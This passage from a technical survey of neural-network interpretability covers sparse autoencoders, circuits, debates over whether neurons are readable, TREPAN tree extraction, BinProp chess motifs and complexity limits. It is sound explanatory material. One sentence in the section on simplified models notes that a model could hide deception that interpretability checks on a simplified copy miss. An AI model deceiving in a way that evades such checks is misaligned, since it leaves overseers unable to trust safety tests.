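### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and circuits

For larger models, researchers have tried to automate the search for a better set of units. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention layers pass information between tokens. Between the attention layers are layers of hidden units, usually called MLP neurons, which add their results to the residual stream.

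Individual neurons looked like a poor place to start, because a single neuron can respond to several apparently unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023) described one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A popular explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across many neurons.

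A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those patterns. It is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activity $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It calculates how active each feature is and then rebuilds the original activity:

$$f_k = g(\mathbf{w}_k \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}) + c_k), \qquad \mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_k f_k \mathbf{d}_k + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

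Here $f_k$ is the activation of feature $k$, and $\mathbf{d}_k$ is its pattern. The function $g$ makes most of the activations zero. Training sets the patterns, the weights $\mathbf{w}_k$, and the constants $\mathbf{b}$ and $c_k$. The last term, $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, is what the features fail to reproduce. Training keeps this error small with only a few features active at a time.

The features come without names. To name one, researchers collect passages in which it is strongly active and ask what they have in common, and usually a language model writes the answer. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes this process for Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activity during chat conversations, labelled the features automatically, and then changed feature activations to see how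 the model's output changed. The last part matters because a label based on examples is only a guess about what the feature does. (Researchers can also find nameable features in untrained networks.)

A transcoder is similar, but it approximates a layer's calculation instead of just rewriting the layer's activity. Researchers can then trace how features in one layer affect features in another. The result is a circuit, a small network of features or neurons that accounts for a particular behaviour.

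Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, explain how to score a circuit. Their main test, which they took from Marks, Rager and colleagues, uses unfinished sentences such as "The parents", and measures how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". The researchers keep the units in the circuit, replace the activations of all the others with their averages, and measure how much of the preference survives:

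$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where $m$ is the average strength of the preference. A score of 1 means that the circuit is sufficient on its own. They also do the reverse, averaging the circuit's units and keeping the rest, to check that the preference disappears. The third step of the M-of-N algorithm used much the same idea when it set groups of weights to zero.

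### How much the features leave out

A circuit usually explains one prompt or one narrow kind of prompt, whereas M-of-N rules applied to every possible input. A circuit's high faithfulness on subject-verb agreement therefore doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour researchers can explain.

Broader tests have been less encouraging. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used transcoders to replace all the MLP neurons in an Anthropic language model. The replacement predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. The researchers could improve the match on a particular prompt by adding the transcoders' errors back in, but those errors remained unexplained. They said their circuits gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the circuits explained only part of what the model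 was doing.

A small error in reconstructing a layer can also do more harm than it appears to. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders then available into a language model reduced its performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. His estimate is rough and the methods have changed since, but the comparison is useful because a description can miss a lot of what a model has learned and still predict most of the text, since common words are easy to predict. This is the same problem as high overall fidelity but low fidelity on the disagreement set.

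Arora and colleagues list other faults. A concept may split into several features, or one feature may absorb cases that seem to belong to another. On the verb test, they could do without learned features. Using a better method for deciding which neurons mattered, they found a circuit of about 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000 in Llama 3.1 8B, that had almost perfect faithfulness. This approach has no error term because the neurons are the model's own parts.

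They also studied questions that require two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step, the state, and the researchers could change the model's answer by altering those neurons' activations. This is a modest example of extracting latent knowledge, since the state doesn't appear in the answer, but the researchers already knew to look for it.

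### Whether the neurons were readable all along

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. He had helped produce some of the best-known evidence for superposition, which he now thinks he and others misread. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, his team estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and the team doesn't yet understand 2–4%. A project he started at OpenAI, published in 2023, had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

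According to Cammarata, most apparent polysemanticity arises because neurons expand to detect related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it combined unrelated things.

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. 雷峰网's *推翻一切！*, a report in the Chinese technology press, describes Cammarata's new interpretation that the neuron detects V shapes, including foxes' faces and jets of flame, and that round shapes push it in the opposite direction. He also reduced one layer of the same model from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained it. The 10 neurons remained readable and covered broader categories, whereas superposition would predict a jumble.

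Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation must be before it can be ignored. This is a serious weakness in the 90% figure, because almost any collection of examples can count as one job if the description is broad enough. A better test is whether the description predicts what the neuron does.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a written description of a neuron, another language model could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that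 such a replacement could repair. The descriptions are therefore informative, but they leave out a fair amount even where neurons are most active. The researchers also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were distributed across neurons, so they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented related concepts, so researchers could still interpret them.

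The strongest evidence against Cammarata's optimism concerns the number of neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations for each token and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 2.9%. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons. It also has a shared group that processes every token, and the researchers left that group alone. The pseudonymous research group inneratom-ai (2026) calculated in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that, counting the shared group, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

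The group then tested 23 models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons, though these were a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 for each token, and the largest about 286,000. A 2.9% rise isn't trivial, since doubling a language model's training compute typically reduces its loss by only a few per cent.

These results don't contradict the claim that most neurons have a readable function, which the group plans to test but hasn't yet published a test of. But labeling every neuron would not explain the model. If 286,000 neurons matter for one token, a perfect label for each would still leave far more to read than SUBSET's 322 rules. Circuits of 200 neurons are manageable because someone has first chosen a narrow question.

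### The old assumptions in the new methods

Sparse autoencoders and neuron studies allow features and neurons to have any level of activation, rather than just on or off, and circuit methods use those levels in their calculations. The written labels are less precise and mostly describe when a unit is strongly active, which is where Tigges and colleagues found that descriptions worked best. The weak connections that M-of-N extraction removed mattered in combination, and weak activations may too, even though each is easy to dismiss on its own.

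The new methods also don't need prior rules to supply the names, so researchers can use them on networks with random starting weights. They still assume that a short label can capture what a unit does and that the label will stay accurate in new contexts. Shone and Dunlap give an example of how this can fail. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" when the question is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

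The labels still name concepts that people already have, because the people and language models who write them learned their vocabulary from human sources. In Towell and Shavlik's networks, a concept missing from the original rules could end up under the name of an existing one. Similarly, a feature that represents something new to science might be labeled as the nearest familiar idea. Even a concept as familiar as "V shape" was mislabeled for years in the case of the cat-and-car neuron. New concepts may also be among the 2–4% of neuron poles that Cammarata's team couldn't explain, but nothing about an unexplained neuron shows whether it represents a new concept or noise.

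## Querying the network and fitting a readable model to its answers

Pedagogical methods learn only from the network's answers, so they don't require naming hidden units. They work on any model that people can query, even if its weights are secret.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

The standard example is TREPAN, which extracts a decision tree. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, designed it to fix a weakness of ordinary tree-learning programs. Each question in a tree divides the training examples among its branches, so few examples may be left for choosing the questions near the bottom. The network can label any number of new cases, so TREPAN uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each question.

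TREPAN needs cases that would reach the question's node, or place in the tree. Suppose a case reaches the node only if $x_1$ is true and at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is true. TREPAN fixes enough values to meet these conditions and draws the others at random, using each feature's frequencies in the training data. A cruder method is to draw complete cases at random and discard those that don't reach the node. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) points out that this produces few new cases deep in a tree.

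Most tree-learning programs finish one branch before they start the next. TREPAN always works on the node $n$ with the highest value of

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those cases on which the tree already agrees with the network. The product is the share of all cases that arrive at this node and get a different answer from the network's. A node with 40% of the cases and 95% fidelity scores 0.02, so TREPAN expands it before a node with 5% of the cases and 70% fidelity, which scores 0.015. This raises overall fidelity quickly, but it leaves rare cases until last even when the tree describes them badly.

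Each question is an M-of-N test. TREPAN starts with the single condition that best separates the network's answers, then tries adding conditions. With each addition, it can keep M the same, turning "2 of {a, b}" into "2 of {a, b, c}", or raise M by one, which gives "3 of {a, b, c}".

TREPAN turns a node into a leaf, which gives a fixed answer, once a sample shows with 95% confidence that the network gives the same answer for at least 95% of the node's cases. Between 50 and 60 unanimous answers are enough. If the network gives a different answer for 2% of the node's cases, a sample of that size will miss all of them about a third of the time. The tree also stops growing at 15 questions, a limit Craven and Shavlik set to keep it readable.

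### How much of the network's advantage survived

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease in 303 patients, recognising promoters among 468 DNA sequences, recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins among 20,000 examples, and predicting the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes. On all four, the networks were more accurate than trees that C4.5 learned directly from the data. That lead is the reason for using a network, so a natural question is how much of it the extracted tree keeps:

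$$\text{surviving advantage} = \frac{\text{accuracy of TREPAN} - \text{accuracy of C4.5}}{\text{accuracy of network} - \text{accuracy of C4.5}}$$

For heart disease, this is (81.8 − 71.0) / (84.5 − 71.0), or 80%.

| Problem | Network | C4.5 | TREPAN | Surviving advantage | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 80% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 52% | 85.7% |
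| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 29% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 53% | 95.9% |

On protein coding, the tree agreed with the network on 92.4% of test cases but kept only 29% of the network's 3.8-percentage-point lead. They disagreed on 7.6% of cases, so the tree could lose most of such a small lead without much effect on fidelity.

These problems have only two possible answers, so whenever the tree and network disagree, exactly one of them is right. On protein coding, disagreements account for 7.6 points, and the network is 2.7 points more accurate. The tree must therefore have replaced about 5.2 points' worth of the network's right answers with wrong ones and corrected about 2.5 points' worth of its mistakes. On promoters, the same calculation shows that the tree corrected about 60% of the network's mistakes. Like Towell and Shavlik's rules for promoters, the tree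 would be a poor guide to why the network made those mistakes.

Craven and Shavlik didn't report how often C4.5's trees agreed with the networks. On the protein-coding problem, their accuracy figures are consistent with agreement anywhere from 84.4% to 96.2%, so a tree trained without the network's answers might have matched TREPAN's fidelity. The 2017 paper on model extraction did compare its trees with those of CART, another standard tree-learning program. Its trees had higher fidelity on every problem, but for a network that classified breast cancers the scores were close, at 0.956 out of 1 against CART's 0.949.

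The figures for how much of the network's advantage survived need some caution, because TREPAN's trees were kept small. On protein coding they averaged 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5, so the loss might come from the size limit rather than from extraction itself. Craven repeated the work in his thesis with a limit of 31 questions, at least 10,000 cases for each question, and a slightly wider search for M-of-N tests. The protein-coding tree then scored 93.1%, against 90.4% for C4.5, so 73% of the network's lead survived.

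The new trees still averaged only 9 questions, so a higher limit on questions doesn't explain the improvement. The questions had grown longer, raising the average number of conditions in a tree from 36 to about 70. The 29% figure therefore reflects one set of choices about how to extract a tree. The surviving advantage also rose to 87% for heart disease and 64% for voting, but fell to 43% for promoters.

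The size limit mattered on another problem in the thesis, predicting where the stress falls in English words. An improved version of ID2-of-3, a program that learns trees of M-of-N tests directly from data, beat TREPAN there by 85.3% to 83.9%. Its trees averaged 137 questions, compared with 26 for TREPAN's. Craven attributed the difference in performance to TREPAN's trees not being allowed to grow large enough.

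Some of the lead TREPAN has over C4.5 could come from the form of TREPAN's questions, since C4.5 uses only one condition per question. ID2-of-3 is therefore arguably a fairer baseline. Using the original ID2-of-3 as the baseline for the 1996 results lowers the surviving advantage on protein coding from 29% to 16%. On the other three problems, it is between 58% and 73%.

Some of the differences are also tiny. On voting, the network classified only 13 more members of Congress correctly than C4.5 did, and TREPAN classified 7 more than C4.5. On promoters, TREPAN's lead over C4.5 wasn't statistically significant. The general finding is better supported than any single percentage. *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks* (Dancey, 2008) tested a similar method on 16 datasets and also found that extracted trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from the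 data.

A tree with low fidelity can still keep the advantage. In his thesis, Craven applied TREPAN to a network that predicted whether the dollar would rise or fall against the German mark the next day. A tree with five questions agreed with the network on only about 80% of days, yet it was right 60.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the network and 52.8% for C4.5. Trading on the tree's predictions would also have earned about as much as trading on the network's. Craven thought the tree mostly missed small fluctuations, where the network predicted almost no change. With only 216 test days, none of the differences in accuracy were significant.

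### Where the queries come from

Fidelity is always measured on a particular collection of cases. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) make this explicit in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, where they define fidelity as the probability that the surrogate and the model agree on a case drawn from a distribution $D$. They then ask how many queries are needed to guarantee a given fidelity.

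The basic argument is short. Suppose a tree's fidelity is below $1-\varepsilon$. The chance that it still agrees with the network on $m$ cases drawn independently from $D$ is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. If there are $N$ possible trees, the chance that any such tree passes is at most $Ne^{-\varepsilon m}$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

$$m \geq \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{N}{\delta}$$

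With a million possible trees, about 340 queries are enough to be 95% confident that a tree which agrees on all of them has a fidelity of at least 95%. Ozaki and colleagues derived a version of this bound that tolerates a few disagreements, and used it to extract trees describing how BERT-based language models, an older type of transformer, associate occupations with gender. The trees showed the same kind of bias that earlier work had found.

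The guarantee applies only to cases from $D$, and the surrogate could still disagree with the network on any 5% of them. The chess surrogate that only copies the masters, for example, would satisfy a guarantee of 95% fidelity. Guaranteeing fidelity on the disagreement set would require queries drawn from that set.

Craven tested several ways of drawing queries. Drawing every possible case with equal probability reduced fidelity on three of six problems, because TREPAN used its queries on cases that hardly ever occur. The worst result was on diagnosing faults in telephone lines, where TREPAN's usual method also reduced fidelity, to 89.3% from the more than 95% Craven got with only the real training cases. The usual method draws most features separately, so it can produce combinations that never occur, much as drawing people's heights and weights separately would produce many very tall people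 who weigh very little. The telephone data had many features that depended on each other in this way.

Testing a tree on different kinds of cases doesn't always reduce fidelity. Craven extracted a tree with four questions from a network that controlled elevators in a simulated ten-storey building better than the best hand-designed methods. He took the training cases from a period when everyone was travelling down. The tree agreed with the network 89.4% of the time under those conditions, and 90.8% and 91.9% of the time when he added different amounts of upward traffic. Most disagreements came when the network rated stopping and continuing about equally. That is reassuring, but Craven measured agreement, not waiting times, and small advantages of one choice over the other could add up over thousands of decisions.

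### Agreement on familiar cases

A surrogate that matches the model on familiar cases may fail on unfamiliar ones, which is a worry when the goal is to extract new knowledge. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found the same problem with small transformers, although they simplified the networks' internal calculations instead of fitting a tree to their answers.

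Researchers trained networks on sequences of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket still open. An attention layer does this by comparing a list of numbers for the current position with lists for earlier positions. The researchers compressed each list to as few as four numbers. On familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often made different predictions.

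The compressed lists kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer details. The coarse information was enough for the easier, familiar cases. A researcher who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated what the original could do.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. The researchers made the attention layer use only the highest-scoring earlier position instead of a weighted mixture of positions. The simplified network matched the original well on new arrangements, but it did slightly better than the original on nesting deeper than in training. So matching the original on one kind of unfamiliar case didn't ensure that it would match on another.

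Larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code gave a similar result. Simplified versions agreed with them less often on three other programming languages than on Java, although deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying a single component reduced agreement on such words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

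These networks were tiny by current standards, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. Still, the problem matters most for the knowledge people most want to extract, since a model's discoveries are likely to concern unusual cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises a related problem for safety testing. If researchers find no circuit for deception in a simplified copy of a model, it isn't clear that the original is safe, because the two may work differently, as the clock and pizza networks do.

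### BinProp: chess ideas as short programs

TREPAN's questions can refer only to the network's inputs. This works when the inputs are votes or DNA letters, but a chess program's inputs are pieces on squares, and a useful explanation needs ideas like an exposed king. Language models can propose many such ideas, and a chess engine can check whether they matter.

Checking is important because a familiar chess idea can be a bad guide to play. In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2022) wrote seven standard tactics, including forks and pins, as logical rules that suggest moves. They compared these moves with those chosen by the engine Stockfish in about 326,000 positions. All seven rules did worse than random moves by Stockfish's evaluation, but five did better than random by the evaluation of a weaker engine trained to play like a human beginner.

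*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, October 2026) presents BinProp, a method that aims to explain why the chess engine Stockfish prefers one move to another. Stockfish is far stronger than any human player, and combines a search through millions of positions with a neural network that evaluates them. BinProp uses Stockfish to select ideas, and describes the engine's preferences with motifs, which are short programs that take a position and return true or false.

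BinProp first builds a general collection of motifs. Stockfish labels 100,000 positions in which the player to move is clearly ahead, by between 1.25 and 2.5 pawns, and 100,000 in which that player is behind by the same amount. A language model then proposes motifs one at a time, and BinProp measures how much more often each is true in winning positions ($W$) than in losing ones ($L$):

$$\Delta(f) = \Pr[f = \text{true} \mid W] - \Pr[f = \text{true} \mid L]$$

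For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" is true in 61.5% of winning positions and 5.5% of losing ones, so its $\Delta$ is 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if its $\Delta$ is above 1 percentage point and it doesn't overlap too much with a better one. The language model gets the results and tries again, for 100 rounds.

To explain a move, BinProp has Stockfish play out several continuations after that move and after a weaker alternative. It then looks for motifs that are usually true after the move and usually false after the alternative. It scores each motif by multiplying how well it fits the example positions by $\Delta$, and picks the top three. A language model then turns these into prose.

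### Nearby negatives

Many irrelevant facts distinguish the positions that follow one move from those that follow another. Press and Golubev call motifs based on such facts brittle. In one of their examples, "Black has a pawn on d6" is true after the better move and false after the alternative, but does little to explain why the better move is good.

Nearby negatives are used to detect motifs that fit the good positions without describing the advantage. Each one starts with the better move and the good play after it, but at a later turn the player with the advantage makes a weaker move that loses the advantage. The resulting position looks much like the good ones, and Black still has a pawn on d6, but a motif that describes the advantage should now be false.

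Press and Golubev show the language model four good and four bad example positions for each question, but no nearby negatives. They then test its motifs on eight new good positions, eight new bad ones and eight nearby negatives. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups. The pawn motif would therefore score close to zero, however well it separated the two moves.

Press and Golubev compared BinProp with asking a language model directly for motifs in each position. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 0.031 across 100 positions when asked directly and 0.296 with BinProp, the highest score of the eight models. One of its direct answers checked only whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5, which was also true in every nearby negative. The average score rose for all eight models, although the confidence interval for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's improvement included zero. BinProp also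 helped every model in Go and shogi. In draughts it helped seven of the eight, but Fable 5's score fell from 0.355 to 0.241.

Nearby negatives are valuable for testing any surrogate because they concentrate the test on positions where an easy but wrong explanation fails. A disagreement set between experts and models serves the same purpose.

### What the scores mean

An average of 0.296 is lower than random guessing would produce. A program that answered true or false at random for every position would be right about half the time on each group of eight, and the lowest of three such results would average about 0.35. None of the eight models scored that high in chess.

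This means that the score partly rewards answers that vary from position to position, though the motifs may still be useful. A sensible motif usually gives similar positions the same answer, so it often fails on a whole group at once, while random answers spread their mistakes evenly. Some of the improvement over direct prompting could have come from this reward for variation, since the answers for a motif about the square a queen stands on hardly vary.

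There is better evidence that the motifs contain real chess knowledge. Press and Golubev fitted a simple formula to predict Stockfish's evaluation from each set of ten motifs. Random answers would not help such a formula. They then checked how often the formula preferred the continuation that began with Stockfish's best move. Formulas built from sets with higher scores agreed with Stockfish more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

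Press and Golubev also report a score of 0.660, but they used the test results to choose the best motif for each position. They chose from up to 24 motifs, with at most three from each of the eight models. Choosing this way raises the score even if none of the motifs contains any information, and the same procedure with 24 random programs would give about 0.60. The 0.660 is therefore weak evidence that a better way of choosing among these motifs would find much better explanations.

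Their own tests suggest that choosing among motifs is hard. Checking that a motif fitted the example positions helped, but among motifs that passed, BinProp's ranking was no more reliable than picking at random. Experiments on the discovery process also gave mixed results. In short runs, for instance, Fable 5 did better when it proposed each motif without seeing earlier results.

### Asking chess masters

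Fifteen titled players, none of them grandmasters, compared BinProp's explanations with those from direct prompting. For each question, they saw two positions and two explanations by the same language model, and were asked which explanation better showed why one position was better than the other. They didn't know which method had produced which explanation.

They preferred BinProp in 59.9% of 232 responses. The 95% confidence interval ran from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the result is compatible with no preference. When two players answered the same question, they made the same choice only 63% of the time. On questions where everyone agreed, the preference for BinProp rose to 74.6%, but there were only 71 such responses and the interval was wider, from 48.4% to 94.7%.

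The study measured which explanations the players liked, and a player may well like an explanation because it sounds familiar. It didn't test whether anyone could use the explanations to find better moves. Researchers have run that kind of test with grandmasters, using concepts from the chess program AlphaZero. The players also read prose that a language model had written from the motifs, while the scores came from the motifs' code.

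### The engine's reasoning

Press and Golubev say their measure shows how well motifs separate good positions from bad ones, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". In Zhou's terms, BinProp extracts rules using the engine rather than for it. Stockfish supplies moves and evaluations, and the ideas come from a language model that learned about chess from other sources.

Chess players already know most of the ideas. Material advantage and the advantage of having two bishops each appear in most of the collections. A few motifs are stranger, such as one from GLM-5.2 that counts only the pieces in a small block of squares near the centre. Press and Golubev measured how much each motif differed from other models' motifs, but not whether it was new to chess players.

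Press and Golubev's analysis of the most famous move in computer Go shows that an explanation can be separate from the program that made the decision. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Press and Golubev list three motifs that hold after this move but not after three alternatives. Another program, KataGo, chose the alternatives and evaluated the positions. The motifs may well describe what was good about the move, but Press and Golubev could have found them without access to AlphaGo.

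## How short, how faithful and how costly an extraction can be

The common claim that rule extraction "did not scale" to larger networks can refer to three different problems. Every faithful description of a network may be long. A short one may exist but take too much computation to find. Or a short description may be available, but proving that it is true of the network may take too much computation. Faster computers help with finding and checking descriptions, but they can't shorten one that is already as short as possible.

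### The length of a complete description

Consider a network with 20 yes-or-no inputs that outputs 1 when at least 10 of them are true. A single M-of-N rule, "10 of 20", describes it completely. In plain if-then rules, where every listed condition must hold, the same description takes

$$\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$$

rules, one for each way of choosing 10 inputs from 20. No cleverer set of plain rules is shorter. Take a case with exactly 10 true inputs. A rule that covers it must require all 10, because otherwise the rule would still apply after one of them became false, when the output should be 0. So each of the 184,756 cases of this kind needs its own rule.

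Parity, where the output is 1 if an odd number of inputs are true, is worse. As with the eight-input XOR network, each plain rule covers only one case. Half of the $2^{20}$ cases have an odd count, so parity needs $2^{19}$ = 524,288 plain rules. Twenty M-of-N rules are enough if they are applied in order: the output is 0 if at least 20 inputs are true, otherwise 1 if at least 19 are true, and so on down to "at least 1". If no rule applies, the output is 0.

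The language of the description therefore matters a great deal. For example, *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) uses rules about metafeatures, which are broader groups of features, because rules about individual words or actions would be too numerous to read.

But a new language shortens some descriptions and lengthens others, and no language makes them all short. Twenty yes-or-no inputs can be combined in 1,048,576 ways, so there are $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ functions that assign a yes or no to every combination. At most $2^b$ of them can have descriptions of $b$ bits. In any language, therefore, fewer than one in a thousand of these functions has a description at least 11 bits shorter than the million-bit table that lists every answer.

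Unlike a random table, a trained network has weights that describe it exactly, often in far less space than a table would take, even if nobody can read them. Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, called networks "their own best description" and doubted that anyone would find a way to turn arbitrary networks into accurate, compact rules.

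When a network's output is a continuous number, the usual rule languages can't describe it completely. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved this for networks of ReLU units, which output their total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A finite set of if-then and M-of-N rules can fully determine such a network's output only if the output is constant. To prove this, Wurm takes a small region where each rule applies either everywhere or nowhere, and alters the network so that each point in the region gets a value the original network gave to some point there. The rules only restrict which values are allowed, so the altered network still satisfies them all.

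This limit also comes from the language the rules are written in. A ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so a finite list of rules could describe it if the rules could contain formulas such as "the output is $2x + 1$". There might still be far too many pieces to read.

### What the last few per cent cost

*NN2Rules* shows what full fidelity requires on small, real problems. The method goes through a ReLU network layer by layer and divides the possible inputs into groups within which each unit computes a weighted sum. It then lists the groups for which the final output is positive, without approximation.

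The researchers tested it on networks with hidden layers of six and three units. They also made a shorter list for each network by keeping only the rules that matched at least one training case.

| Problem | Rules in short list | Fidelity of short list | Fidelity on the network's errors | Rules for 100% fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 12,802 |
| Contraception | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% | 2,064 |
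| Nursery admission | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% | 280 |
| Car acceptability | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% | 182 |

The income network predicts whether someone in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Gaining the last 0.8 percentage points of fidelity to the network took 12,249 extra rules. The network has 277 weights and biases, so the complete rule set, which is meant to be readable, is much longer than the network it describes.

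An ordinary decision tree, trained on the census data without the network's answers, already agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases. Raising agreement to 99.2% took 553 rules. The network was only 1.1 percentage points more accurate than the tree, and the rules kept about 73% of that lead.

The extra 12,249 rules may contain little worth knowing. None of them matched anyone in the training data, so many probably describe how the network would respond to combinations of age, job and education that rarely occur. The list is also long partly because the algorithm processes features in a fixed order and can split one natural rule into many. A better algorithm might produce a shorter exact list.

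Full fidelity required only 38 more rules for nursery admissions and 19 more for cars. Leaving out the 38 nursery rules lowered overall fidelity by only 1.5 points, but the shorter list missed almost half of the network's errors. On the income problem, by contrast, leaving out 96% of the rules hardly affected fidelity on errors. Anyone pruning a list to make it readable should therefore check which cases the discarded rules covered, especially if they want to know where a model departs from the expected answer.

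Other approaches face the same trade-off. *RuleMatrix* (2018), which presents extracted rules visually, describes the conflict between fidelity and complexity as an intrinsic limitation of its method. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) converts networks into decision trees with full fidelity, but each test in the trees uses a weighted sum of several inputs, which makes it about as hard to read as a unit in the network.

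### Searching for short rules

Even when a short description exists, finding it can require searching through a very large number of rules. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are already about 3.5 billion candidates. El Mekkaoui and colleagues identify this search as the major problem with methods that propose rules and test them.

In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1994) avoided much of the search by treating extraction as a learning problem. Their program ran the network on selected cases and generalised from the outputs, an approach that TREPAN later applied to decision trees. This was more efficient than conventional searches, but learning from examples doesn't guarantee the shortest or most faithful description.

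Probably no general method can provide that guarantee in a practical amount of time. Golea showed in 1996 that finding the shortest set of if-then rules equivalent to a trained network is intractable in the worst case, as Tickle and colleagues reported two years later. As networks grow, every known method takes impractically long on at least some of them.

Explaining a single answer from a network can be intractable too. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares several questions someone might ask about a model's answer. In its example, a journal uses a program to reject papers. An author could ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, or for a set of facts that guarantees rejection whatever else the paper contains, such as "more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points".

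| Question | Decision tree | Single unit | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters the answer? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles the answer? | NP-complete | Fast | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Does this set of inputs settle the answer? | Fast | Fast | co-NP-complete |
| With these inputs fixed, how many cases get a yes? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

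"Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other labels are for classes of problems that no known method solves fast in every case, and most researchers think no such method exists. $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are probably harder than NP-complete ones.

For a single unit, it is easy to find the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the answer. A program ranks the inputs by how strongly they push towards that answer, then keeps them in that order until the remaining inputs can't change it. This method doesn't work for networks with hidden layers because an input's effect can depend on the values of the others.

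Turning a network into rules doesn't necessarily make these questions easier. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, examined nine questions, including whether a feature ever matters and whether adding a feature can turn a yes into a no. All nine were tractable for decision trees, but none was tractable for networks or for sets or ordered lists of if-then rules. Someone could read any one of the 12,802 income rules in a few seconds and still have no practical way to work out what the rules imply together.

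Approximate extraction now takes much less computation. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* presents ECLAIRE, a method whose running time grows cubically, whereas DeepRED's grew exponentially. Doubling the size still makes ECLAIRE do about eight times the work. Pruning intermediate rules makes it faster and its output shorter but can reduce fidelity, and users may have to try many settings to find a good balance.

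### Proving that a rule holds

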